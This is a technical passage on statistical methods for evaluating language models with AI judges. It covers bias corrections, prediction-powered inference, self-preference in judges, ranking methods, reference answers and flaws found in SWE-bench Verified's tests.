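Fiedler then used real answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. Each judge saw a model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. MMLU-Pro has an answer key, so Fiedler could hide most of the labels and compare each estimate with the truth.

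The labelled sample was a random third of the questions, 239 in biology and 430 in mathematics. The shared correction used labels only for Qwen 2.5's answers, to simulate adding Gemma 3 as a new model without further labelling. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points, with 95% intervals. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models. The separate Rogan–Gladen corrections used twice as many.

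| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw verdicts | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Separate Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ with labels for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
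| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |

In biology, Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. This made Gemma 3, the better model, look 12.7 points worse than Qwen 2.5. J was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on Gemma 3, and dividing the raw gap by Qwen 2.5's J widened it to 33.0 points.

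Favouritism towards related models cannot explain this, because the Gemma 4 judge also passed only 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers, compared with 97.5% of Qwen 2.5's. One possible cause is the missing final answer. If Gemma 3 often chose the right option after an incomplete explanation, that could have led both judges to fail those answers.

### Why PPI++ overshot

In biology, PPI++ got the direction of the gap right, but its estimates were about three times the true size. With all 239 labels for each model, the interval for Mistral Large was +9.0 to +19.5 points, which excludes the true gap of 4.8.

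The likely reason is an unlucky labelled sample. Fiedler's reported error rates for that sample match 193 correct answers out of 239 for Gemma 3 and 163 for Qwen 2.5, a gap of 12.6 points. The true gap, measured on the remaining two thirds of the questions, was only 4.8 points.

A good judge would have corrected much of this. But with a J of 0.09, the best tuning weight for Gemma 3 is only about 0.05, so PPI++ left the label-based estimate almost unchanged, at 80.6% instead of the true 76.6%. For Qwen 2.5 the weight was about 0.5, and the correction happened to make the estimate worse, lowering it from 68.2% to 66.5% when the true score was 71.8%. Mistral Large passed 86.6% of the labelled answers and 82.6% of the others, which suggested that the labelled questions were easier than average for Qwen 2.5, but they were in fact harder.

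PPI++ therefore gave the right sign mainly because it relied on the labels. The estimates for the two judges used the same labelled questions, so their similar overshoot is not independent evidence of a flaw in the method.

### Mathematics: good diagnostics, wrong conclusion

Fiedler proposes two checks before trusting a shared correction. J should be reasonably high on each model, and the difference in J between the models, ΔJ, should be close to zero. In biology, both checks gave clear warnings. The interval for ΔJ with Mistral Large ran from −0.46 to −0.13.

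The case for sharing labels looked much better in mathematics. The Gemma 4 judge had a J of 0.64 on Gemma 3 and 0.67 on Qwen 2.5, and the interval for the difference, ΔJ, ran from −0.14 to +0.08, which includes zero. But although the two models were practically tied, the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

ΔJ did not reveal the problem because it adds the differences in sensitivity and specificity, while the bias formula subtracts one from the other. On Gemma 3, the judge's sensitivity was 4.1 points lower and its specificity 1.1 points higher. These differences partly cancel in J, but both lower Gemma 3's estimated score. The bias formula predicts an error of −4.9 points, and the actual error was −4.8. In the extreme case, the differences cancel completely in J. If sensitivity is 5 points higher on the new model and specificity 5 points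 lower, J is the same for both models, but the new model's estimated score is 5/J points too high, whatever its true score.

An evaluator should therefore put both differences into the bias formula rather than rely on ΔJ. Fiedler's engineering results show the same weakness in ΔJ. The interval for ΔJ with Mistral Large included zero, but the judge's specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma 3, and the shared correction turned a true lead of 1.2 points into one of 20.8.

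A raw gap can also be correct only because the judge's errors happen to cancel. On law questions, Mistral Large's scores gave a gap of 2.5 points between two models, close to the true gap of 2.6, even though it overstated both models' scores by 39 points.

### Stronger models make less visible mistakes

The most predictable cause of differing error rates is that judges miss more of a stronger model's mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and judge one another's solutions. To keep the comparison fair, they calculated specificity only on problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once.

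When Qwen2.5-72B judged math solutions, it caught 68% of the wrong ones by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Its sensitivity, the share of correct solutions it accepted, rose slightly with the strength of the evaluated model. Zhou and colleagues found that wrong solutions by weaker models often contain contradictions or other surface errors, while those by stronger models build a coherent argument on an early mistake.

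If an evaluator measured this judge on Llama-3.1-8B and reused the result for Qwen3-32B, the shared correction would overstate the stronger model's score. For example, if the judge's sensitivity were 95% on both models and Qwen3-32B's true score were 80%, its corrected score would be 96%. These models are no longer current, but this problem is a particular concern for new models, because an evaluator's existing labels nearly always come from older, weaker ones.

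### Self-preference and family preference

Judges may also treat their own outputs differently from those of other models. Pombal and colleagues measured this using criteria that a program can check, such as unit tests for code. For outputs that failed a criterion, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. If the ratio of these two rates is 1, the judge shows no self-preference.

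On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for the open model GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 1 for two of the three Gemma models. GPT-5 was right on 97% of all criteria, so its ratio is probably relative to a very low error rate on other models' code. The ratio may also have little to do with favouritism, since a model that misunderstands a task when writing code is likely to misunderstand it again when grading. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow simple instructions, the ratios were much smaller and mostly not statistically significant. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points.

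A judge's preference for related models is harder to measure, because the judge may favour a model simply because it is good. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 pairwise verdicts using judges and contestants from four families of open models. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked heavily biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased, but mostly because Qwen's answers were better. They therefore compared how much support the same family's answers received from different judges. On this measure, all four families got 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from their own judge, with an average of 6.7.

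The familiarity of the text seems to explain much of this preference. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for how predictable each answer was to the judge, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%, although they do not claim that predictability causes the preference.

In a pairwise comparison, family preference makes the judge more likely to pass both good and bad outputs from related models. This raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and ΔJ can miss the change because the two effects offset each other in J. If the preference raises a model's pass rate by 6.7 points and J is 0.5, a correction using error rates measured on an unrelated model overstates the win rate by more than 13 points.

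Self-preference varies between judges, so an evaluator cannot correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every judge's scores. After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores than they deserved.

### Style, labels and shared training

Even strong judges respond to features unrelated to correctness. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 kinds of bias and found Claude 3.7 Sonnet highly susceptible to several. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that both the style of a response and the data used in the judge's later training influence self-preference. Labels on human work may not transfer to model outputs. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that judges were more likely to overrate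 code written by language models than code written by people.

Hiding the author's name from the judge helps with one cause of self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to judge sets of story constraints. The judges themselves or other models had selected each set from a common pool, so writing style could not reveal the source. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made the selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and attributing it to another model lowered its score, whether or not the label was true.

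Hiding the model's name from the judge does not help if both learned the same mistakes. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that two models may agree because they reasoned independently, because both saw the same benchmark answers, or because they share a training process. Agreement alone does not show which explanation is correct.

A judge's error rate can also vary between models without any self-preference. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, inserted false claims into source documents, had GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answer questions from them, and asked the same three models to check the answers against the original documents. Models caught these errors in their own answers about as often as other judges did when checking the same answers (a difference of −0.5 points, interval −2.7 to +1.7). But the Grok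 judge caught 78% of the false claims in GPT's answers and 86% of those in Gemini's. Checking against a source seems to reduce favouritism, but it does not make the judge's specificity the same for every model.

### What it costs to check

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes testing whether a correction carries over to each new model. The evaluator uses labels from one model to fit a curve that predicts the label from the judge's score. For each new model, the evaluator then labels about 50 to 200 outputs and tests whether the average difference between label and prediction is zero. If it isn't, the evaluator fits a new curve or reports no judge-based score for that model.

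The experiment used almost 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-5's scores as ground truth and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. A curve fitted to Llama 3.3 70B passed the test for a second run of the same model, for the same model with a different system prompt, and for the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a version instructed to give unhelpful answers, whose score it overstated by 31 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment on code, the correction also failed when GPT-4o-mini judged its own outputs. The three successes all involved closely related Llama models, so they are only weak evidence that a correction would carry over to a different company's model.

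This kind of curve can fail even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, because the share of good outputs at a given score depends on how good the model is. Landesberg and Narayan changed the share of good outputs in the labelled sample to 30% or 70%, while the test set had about 51%. Their estimates were then off by 14 points in one direction or the other, while Rogan–Gladen stayed within 0.7 points. But when the shares matched, their method gave intervals about nine times narrower than Rogan–Gladen's.

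The test's basic drawback is that the labels collected for it could go straight into PPI, which gives a valid estimate whether or not the old correction carries over. The test and PPI both rely on the average difference between label and prediction, which PPI adds to correct a score.

Passing the test also means little with so few labels. To check a shared Rogan–Gladen correction, the evaluator gives each labelled output a corrected score of (v + q′ − 1)/J′, where v is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and compares the average with the average label. In the running example, a pass counts as 1.125 and a fail as −0.125, and the difference between score and label has a standard deviation of 0.375. Even if the old error rates are known exactly, the check is this precise:

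| Labels on the new model | Bias the check can rule out (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 50 | more than about 10 points |
| 200 | more than about 5 points |
| 600 | more than about 3 points |

Measuring the new model's score to within 3 points would take 384 labels without a judge, and only 238 with tuned PPI. Confirming that reusing labels is accurate enough therefore takes more labels than evaluating the new model with new ones.

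Reusing labels across models can be justified if the conclusion would hold despite any bias the check cannot rule out. Fifty labels might be enough to support a claim that one model beats another by 30 points, but not by 3. Reuse is easier to justify when the same model is evaluated repeatedly. An evaluator who scores a deployed model every week to within 3 points would need 238 labels each time with tuned PPI, or over 12,000 in a year. Measuring the judge's error rates on that model once, with about 600 labels, would give nearly the same precision every week, as long as the model, the judge and the kind of prompts stay the same.

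## Estimating win rates and rankings

Evaluators often care more about which of two models is better, and by how much, than about either model's score. A judge's raw verdicts can rank the models in the wrong order, or rank them correctly but misstate the gap. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human rater both preferred refined code to raw decompiler output in at least 18 of 20 pairs, but the judge reported a gap 2.8 times as large as the human's. Because there was only one human rater, it is unclear whose estimate was closer to the truth.

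### Grading both models on the same questions

Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and another answers 92%. If each model gets its own random questions, the variance of the gap between their scores is the sum of the two scores' variances. With one labeled question per model, that sum is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.1636. Reducing the standard error of the gap to one percentage point therefore requires 0.1636/0.01², or about 1,640 labeled questions per model.

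If both models answer the same questions, a sample with too many hard questions lowers both scores, and much of this error cancels. Only questions that exactly one model gets right affect the gap. Suppose the better model alone is right on 6% of questions and the worse one alone on 4%, so that they differ on 10%. The variance per question is then

share of questions on which they differ − gap² = 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996

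and about 1,000 shared questions are enough. A judge that doubled the value of each label would reduce this to about 500, and the figure for separate questions to about 820 per model.

Questions with fixed answers allow a larger reduction in expert labels, without a judge. If two models give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the question adds nothing to the gap between their scores and doesn't need a label. In the example, exactly one model is right on 10% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. Their answers always differ in the first group and may differ in the second, so an expert has to label only 100 to 140 of the 1,000 questions. This method measures the gap but not either model's score, and it doesn't work for essays or other outputs that never match exactly.

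### The best weights for a gap

Tuned PPI chooses each model's weight to make that model's score as precise as possible. Dorner and colleagues point out that subtracting two such scores does not generally give the most precise gap, because the errors in the two scores can partly cancel. Let d = y₁ − y₂ be the difference between the two models' labels on a question, and let v₁ and v₂ be the judge's verdicts. The best weight for the first model is

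λ₁ = [Cov(d, v₁)Var(v₂) − Cov(d, v₂)Cov(v₁, v₂)] / [(1 + n/N)(Var(v₁)Var(v₂) − Cov(v₁, v₂)²)]

and swapping the models gives λ₂. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the square on the last covariance.) Apart from the factor 1 + n/N, the weights come from an ordinary regression of the gap on both verdicts.

The benefit depends on whether the judge errs on the same questions for both models. The table shows how many labelled questions are needed for a standard error of one point, given the two models above and unlimited verdicts from a judge that is right on 90% of good outputs and 90% of bad ones. Without a judge, 996 are needed.

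| Judge's errors | Each model's own best weight | Best weights for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for the two models | 776 | 733 |
| Always on the same questions | 474 | 359 |

Shared errors do less damage because a judge that misreads a question gets both verdicts wrong, and the mistakes cancel if the models were both right or both wrong. In the last cell, the judge saves 64% of the labels even though it is no more accurate than either model. The factor-of-two theorem limits the savings on each score but does not cover the gap between two scores.

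Real judges will usually save less. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the judge's own answers serve as the key. When the models disagree, a judge error then misgrades both of them. The share of labels saved is about (2a − 1)², where a is the judge's accuracy on the questions where the models disagree. This is 64% when a is 90% and 16% when a is 70%. Questions where two strong models disagree are probably harder than average for the judge too.

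These weights suit a single planned comparison, such as one between a new version of a model and its predecessor. In a ranking, each model would have a different weight, and so a different score, for each opponent. Dorner and colleagues warn that the resulting order might not be transitive.

For example, suppose model A's labels average 90.0%, and the judge's pass rate for A is one percentage point higher on the judge-only outputs than on the labelled ones. The two pass rates are equal for models B and C, so their scores equal their label averages, 90.6% and 90.5%, at any weight. If A's best weight is 0.8 in the comparison with B and 0.3 in the comparison with C, A scores 90.8% against B and 90.3% against C. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

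Using one weight per model avoids such cycles because each model then has one score. *PPI++*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, uses a single weight for all the quantities it estimates, chosen to minimise their total variance. Estimates of some gaps become less precise, but the scores always give a consistent order.

### Debiased win rates and sets of possible ranks

For open-ended outputs, the label is often a person's choice between two replies. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri et al., 2024) defines a model's win rate as the probability that people prefer its output to that of another model picked at random from the group, with a tie counting as a win for neither. The paper estimates this rate with tuned PPI, using human votes as the labels.

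Their method then gives each model a rank set, which is the range of positions it could plausibly hold. For k models:

1. Estimate all the win rates together with their covariances. Each comparison involves two models, so the errors in their win rates are related.
2. For each pair, compute the standard error of the difference, √(Var₁ + Var₂ − 2Cov).
3. Treat the pair as separated if the difference exceeds this standard error times √χ², where χ² is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom.
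4. Set a model's best possible rank to one plus the number of models clearly above it, and its worst to k minus the number clearly below it.

With large samples, there is at least a 95% chance that all the rank sets are correct at once. This joint guarantee makes it harder to separate models. With 12 models, a difference must exceed 4.6 standard errors to separate two of them, compared with 1.96 for a single planned comparison. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons, would require only about 3.4 standard errors for all 66 pairs, so it would separate more models with the same data.

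Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on 12 models from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as judges. They ran the test 1,000 times, each time with 6,336 comparisons, and gave the method the human votes for 990 of them. The reference ranking used the human votes for all 6,336. With GPT-4's verdicts alone, the most likely rank differed from the reference for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. The correction reduced this to 3. The uncorrected rank sets were wrong more often, even though they were narrower and so implied more certainty.

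Combining the 990 human votes with judgments from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus gave a better balance between narrow and correct rank sets than the votes alone, but adding judgments from GPT-3.5 did not. The reference included the same 990 votes, which somewhat favours every method that used them.

The rank sets were still fairly wide, because 990 votes give each model only 165 comparisons. A rough calculation without a judge gives a standard error of about 5.5 points for the difference between two win rates. Two models would have to differ by about 25 points to count as separated, or about 19 with the Bonferroni correction. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so Chatzi and colleagues consider win rates impractical for large groups.

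### Debiased Bradley–Terry scores

Arena leaderboards usually rank models with the Bradley–Terry model, which needs no votes on most pairs. It gives each AI model a score ζ and assumes that

probability that B beats A = 1/(1 + e^(ζA − ζB))

Two models with equal scores each have an even chance of winning, and a model that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. Only differences between scores affect these chances, so the evaluator fixes one model's score at zero. A logistic regression on the votes then estimates the remaining scores by finding the values that make the observed results most probable.

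*AutoEval Done Right* applies PPI to the fitting itself. Logistic regression minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the votes. The debiased version minimises

loss on human votes + λ × (loss on judge-only verdicts − loss on verdicts for the human-voted comparisons)

where each loss is an average per comparison. As in the estimate of a single score, the two judge terms cancel on average.

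The experiment used about 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 20 models, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and hid all but a small number of the votes. The debiased scores were about as precise as scores based on 20% to 25% more human votes. Across several judges, the gain ranged from 20% to 35%, equivalent to adding 40 to 70 votes to a set of 200. The estimated rankings also correlated better with the ranking from all the votes.

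Ranking twenty models means estimating 19 free scores, which is a lot to estimate from a few hundred votes. If a model wins all its labelled comparisons, for instance, its best-fitting score is infinite. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that with few labels on Chatbot Arena, the corrected fits came close to this kind of breakdown and the estimated tuning weight became unstable. When the paper repeated an earlier experiment on MT-Bench, with six systems and GPT-4 as the judge, its own tuned method gained only 1.3% with 500 labels.

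The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that a single score per AI model explains every result. If that were true, mistakes would occur mostly between closely matched items, and the share of inconsistent comparisons would fall quickly as the list grew. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) found that this share stayed roughly constant for AI judges on all four of its datasets. Collecting more verdicts does not fix this inconsistency. The debiased method doesn't require the judge's verdicts to fit Bradley–Terry, but if people's preferences don't fit it either, the scores only summarize those preferences and may mispredict particular pairs.

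### PRECISE: rankings of search results

Evaluating search engines raises a related problem, because people grade individual results but the evaluator wants a score per query. Precision@K, for example, is the share of a query's top K results that are relevant. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapted PPI to such metrics at Amazon. The judge gives each result a probability of being relevant, and the method computes the expected metric over all 2^K combinations of relevant and irrelevant results, instead of over every document in the catalogue.

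Precision@K is the share of the top K results that are relevant, so its expected value is the average of their K probabilities of relevance, whether or not the results are independent. The combinations matter only for metrics that are not simple averages.

On ESCI, a public set of shopping searches, adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 queries to 30 labelled queries lowered the standard error of Precision@4 from 4.45 to 3.50 points. Labelling about 19 more queries would have had the same effect, and the judging cost $946. Another table in the paper lists the standard error for the same setting as 4.45, which would mean no gain, and for 3,000 judged queries as 3.67. Judging 3,000 queries would cost about $47 and lower the error as much as labelling about 14 more queries.

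Divekar and Majumder then used the method, with 100 labelled queries and 8,400 judged ones, to choose between two ways of rewriting customers' queries in an Indian shopping app. Both translated mixed Hindi and English and corrected errors, but one also preserved Indian product terms such as "kurti". In a live test, the simpler version raised daily sales by 4.07% and the other by 1.74%, which Divekar and Majumder present as confirmation of their method's ranking.

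The evidence for the correction is weaker than that suggests. The paper reports six comparisons, covering two definitions of relevance and three values of K. The simpler version scored higher in all six when estimated from the 100 labels alone, but in only three after the correction. Sonnet's judgments alone put the other version ahead in all six, and the correction gave those judgments a weight of 0.95. The corrected differences were all below one point, which is probably too small to distinguish the versions with 100 queries.

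A shorter follow-up by Divekar (2026), *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, repeats these results. It acknowledges that the method has been validated only on Precision@K and that the labelled queries must come from the same distribution as the rest.

### When comparisons cannot reveal the bias

Some evaluators try to remove a known bias, such as a preference for longer answers, without any ground-truth labels. They add a term for length to the Bradley–Terry model, fit it to the judge's verdicts, and rank the models by their fitted scores with the length term left out. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the verdicts contain no information about how large this term should be.

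Let θ be an answer's quality, x its length, and c the judge's preference for length. The judge's verdict on two answers depends on the difference in θ + cx. For any number δ, adding δx to every answer's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves these differences unchanged. If a judge prefers a long answer to a short one 73% of the time, the long answer may be better, or the answers may be equally good and the judge biased. Collecting more verdicts gives a more precise estimate of the 73% but doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

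Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of answers graded by real judges. Every value of c they tried fitted the verdicts equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Software still reports an estimate because it adds an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to length, and the estimate is right only if that assumption is true.

| Dataset | Is length a sign of quality? | Measure | Before correction | After correction |
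|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, "Neighbor" subset | No; built to mislead judges | Agreement with human labels | 58% | 86% |
| SummEval | Yes; people rated longer summaries higher | Best summaries found | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar | Yes; the reference ranking favours detail | Best two answers found | 58% | 52% |

The LLMBar correction used human labels to learn the size of the bias, so it shows that removing a real bias helps but doesn't show that the bias can be found from verdicts alone. Nectar's reference ranking comes from GPT-4, which may itself be biased towards longer responses. In simulations, the correction began to do harm when the correlation between length and quality exceeded a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

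Xu and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. In their tests on 60 sets of answers, no harmful correction passed this check when it used ten or more labels, but even with 40 labels, only 59% of the helpful corrections passed.

The other remedy is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content. If the extra words add nothing, the two versions are equal in quality, and the judge's verdict directly measures its preference for length.

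PPI avoids the problem because it measures the judge's total error against labels, without having to attribute that error to length or any other cause. But it needs labels for every model in the ranking. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, instead use past human votes to rank a new model that has none. They assume that the judge treats the new model like the older ones after adjusting for features such as length. As with any shared calibration, this assumption may fail. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) also calibrates the judge on earlier models, as a stopgap while human votes on the new one accumulate.

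Even if the assumption holds, unlimited judge verdicts leave some uncertainty. Doubling every human score and halving the judge's sensitivity to those scores would produce the same verdicts, so only human votes can determine the scale. This matters little when the two models are about equally good, because rescaling a small gap barely changes it.

### Reporting a ranking

The separate intervals for two models can overlap even when the models really differ. With 1,000 shared questions, the intervals in the first example overlap, at 90% ± 1.9 and 92% ± 1.7, but the interval for the gap is 2 ± 1.96 points, which just excludes zero. *AutoEval Done Right* treats models as tied when their Bonferroni-corrected intervals overlap. This rule is cautious and will declare too many ties when models share questions. Evaluators should publish the interval for each gap they draw conclusions from.

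Two models are tied here when the data cannot separate them, and such ties don't always sort models into separate groups. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), which sorts companies into grades, gives an example with an 80% confidence threshold. Suppose three estimates are 2, 1 and 0, each with a standard error of 1. The confidence that the top one is higher than the bottom one is 92%, but for each neighbouring pair it is only 76%. The middle one is therefore tied with both of the others, but they are not tied with each other. Rank sets (1–2, 1–3 and 2–3) can express this overlap, which would be lost in a single numbered list.

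Before starting, the evaluator should check whether the budget is large enough to distinguish the leading models. The number of labels needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level is the variance per label times (2.8/gap)². The table applies this formula to two models that differ on 10% of shared questions, and to direct human votes between two models, where the variance is about 0.25.

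| True gap, or lead over a 50% win rate | Shared questions | Shared questions if a judge halves the labels | Human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 150 | 780 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 980 | 4,890 |
| 1 point | 7,830 | 3,920 | 19,590 |

Detecting a gap half as large between two models takes four times as many labels, so even with a judge that doubles the value of each label, it still takes twice as many. Comparing the leader with nine rivals under a Bonferroni correction takes about 1.7 times as many labels per pair as a single comparison.

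*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts benchmark scores instead of measuring them, ignores exact ranks because neighbouring models on a leaderboard often have nearly equal scores. It reports how often its predictions put two models in the right order when their true scores differ by a given margin. For gaps of at least five points, the order was right 92.1% of the time. An evaluator can test a judge-based ranking the same way on older models with complete labels, since more precise scores do not guarantee a better choice of winner.

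## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take a network of computers months, but multiplying two proposed factors to check them takes a fraction of a second. Researchers call this difference verification asymmetry. On such tasks, a judge can be worse than the evaluated model at producing answers and still make far fewer mistakes in grading them, so the factor-of-two limit no longer applies.

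The ceiling on τ depends mainly on how many mistakes the judge makes for each mistake of the model. If the judge makes a tenth as many, τ can be at most 20 under the 2/ε bound of Dorner and colleagues, or 18 for a model that is right 90% of the time. Few judges could get near these limits. To reach 18, a judge would have to be certain and right about 98% of the outputs and mark the other 2% as doubtful, exactly half of which would have to be correct. A judge that only passes or fails outputs can reach at most 9.9.

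The table shows what a pass-or-fail judge would save on this model if it were equally accurate on good and bad outputs.

| Judge mistakes per model mistake | Ceiling on τ | τ with unlimited verdicts | τ with 200 labels and 10,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 9.7 | 8.3 |

The ceiling only rules savings out, so the evaluator still has to measure the judge–label correlation.

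### Reference answers

A judge given the correct answer can compare other answers with it instead of solving the problem itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Three analysts marked each answer correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear verdict. Five of the models then graded the answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person.

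The table reports agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa. For pass-or-fail verdicts, ρ is at least as large as kappa when kappa is positive, so kappa then sets a minimum for τ with unlimited verdicts.

| Judge | Kappa, no reference | Kappa, own answer | Kappa, human reference | Minimum τ, no reference | Minimum τ, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
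| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Phi 4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Phi 4 answered only 52% of the finance questions correctly, yet its verdicts would more than double the value of a label when it had human references to judge against. These figures pool the answers of all six models, so the gain for any single model could differ.

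Most of the gain came from questions that the judge could not answer itself. In a second test, the judge had to pick the correct answer from two. On questions that GPT-4o got wrong, its kappa was 0.28 without a reference, 0.14 with its own answer as the reference, and 0.80 with a human one. An evaluator grading a model stronger than the judge needs help on exactly these questions. Krumdick and colleagues also report that a weak judge with good references beats a strong judge with its own, but this was true only for grading single answers (0.63 for Qwen, 0.52 for GPT-4o), not for choosing between two (0.56 and 0.64).

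A judge does worse with a wrong reference answer than with none. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with references that people had edited to contain a mistake. In MT-Bench, 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers for mathematics and reasoning were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gives an area of 0 for a triangle whose area is 3. References that GPT-4o wrote and people verified gave a kappa of 0.61, nearly as high as with human references, so experts can check drafts instead of writing every answer. The drafts should come from a model other than the judge, because a judge's own references make it favour its own answers more.

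Even with a good reference answer, judges can disagree about what counts as a match. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tests models on statutory questions that have official answers. Its AI judge agreed with human raters on 88% of GPT-4o's answers, wrongly failed 10.8%, and wrongly passed 0.9%. It tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. GPT-4o was right on 72% of the questions, so the judge made 0.42 mistakes for every mistake the model made. That ratio limits τ to at most 3.4, and the judge's actual errors give a value of 2.3.

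References also take time to write, which the savings factor leaves out. The judge needs one for every question it grades, not only for the labelled ones. Each finance question in *No Free Labels* took about an hour to create. Writing 10,000 references to save a few hundred labels wouldn't be worthwhile for one model, but a smaller set can be worth the effort when many models answer the same questions.

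### Executable tests and SWE-bench Verified

Software can often be checked by running it. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard coding benchmark, consists of 500 problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that a model receives the code and a description of the problem, then edits the code. The fix counts if it passes unit tests, which are short programs that each check one behaviour. Running the tests requires no understanding of the code and costs almost nothing.

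OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, after three experts had reviewed each problem. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed found flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected working fixes, for instance by requiring a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.

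The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit selected problems that a model had failed. Still, at least 82 of the 500 problems were flawed. A model that solved every problem properly, without guessing any hidden requirement, might have scored as low as 84%. The audit did not examine fixes that passed, so it shows little about how often the tests accept bad code, and it gives no savings factor.

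Flawed tests matter more as models improve, so tests that are excellent for judging one generation of models can be poor for judging the next. Suppose the tests wrongly reject 5% of all fixes and never pass a bad one. For a model that solves half of the problems, there is one test error for every ten model errors, and τ is 5.5. For a model that solves 95%, test errors are as common as model errors, and τ falls to 1.9.

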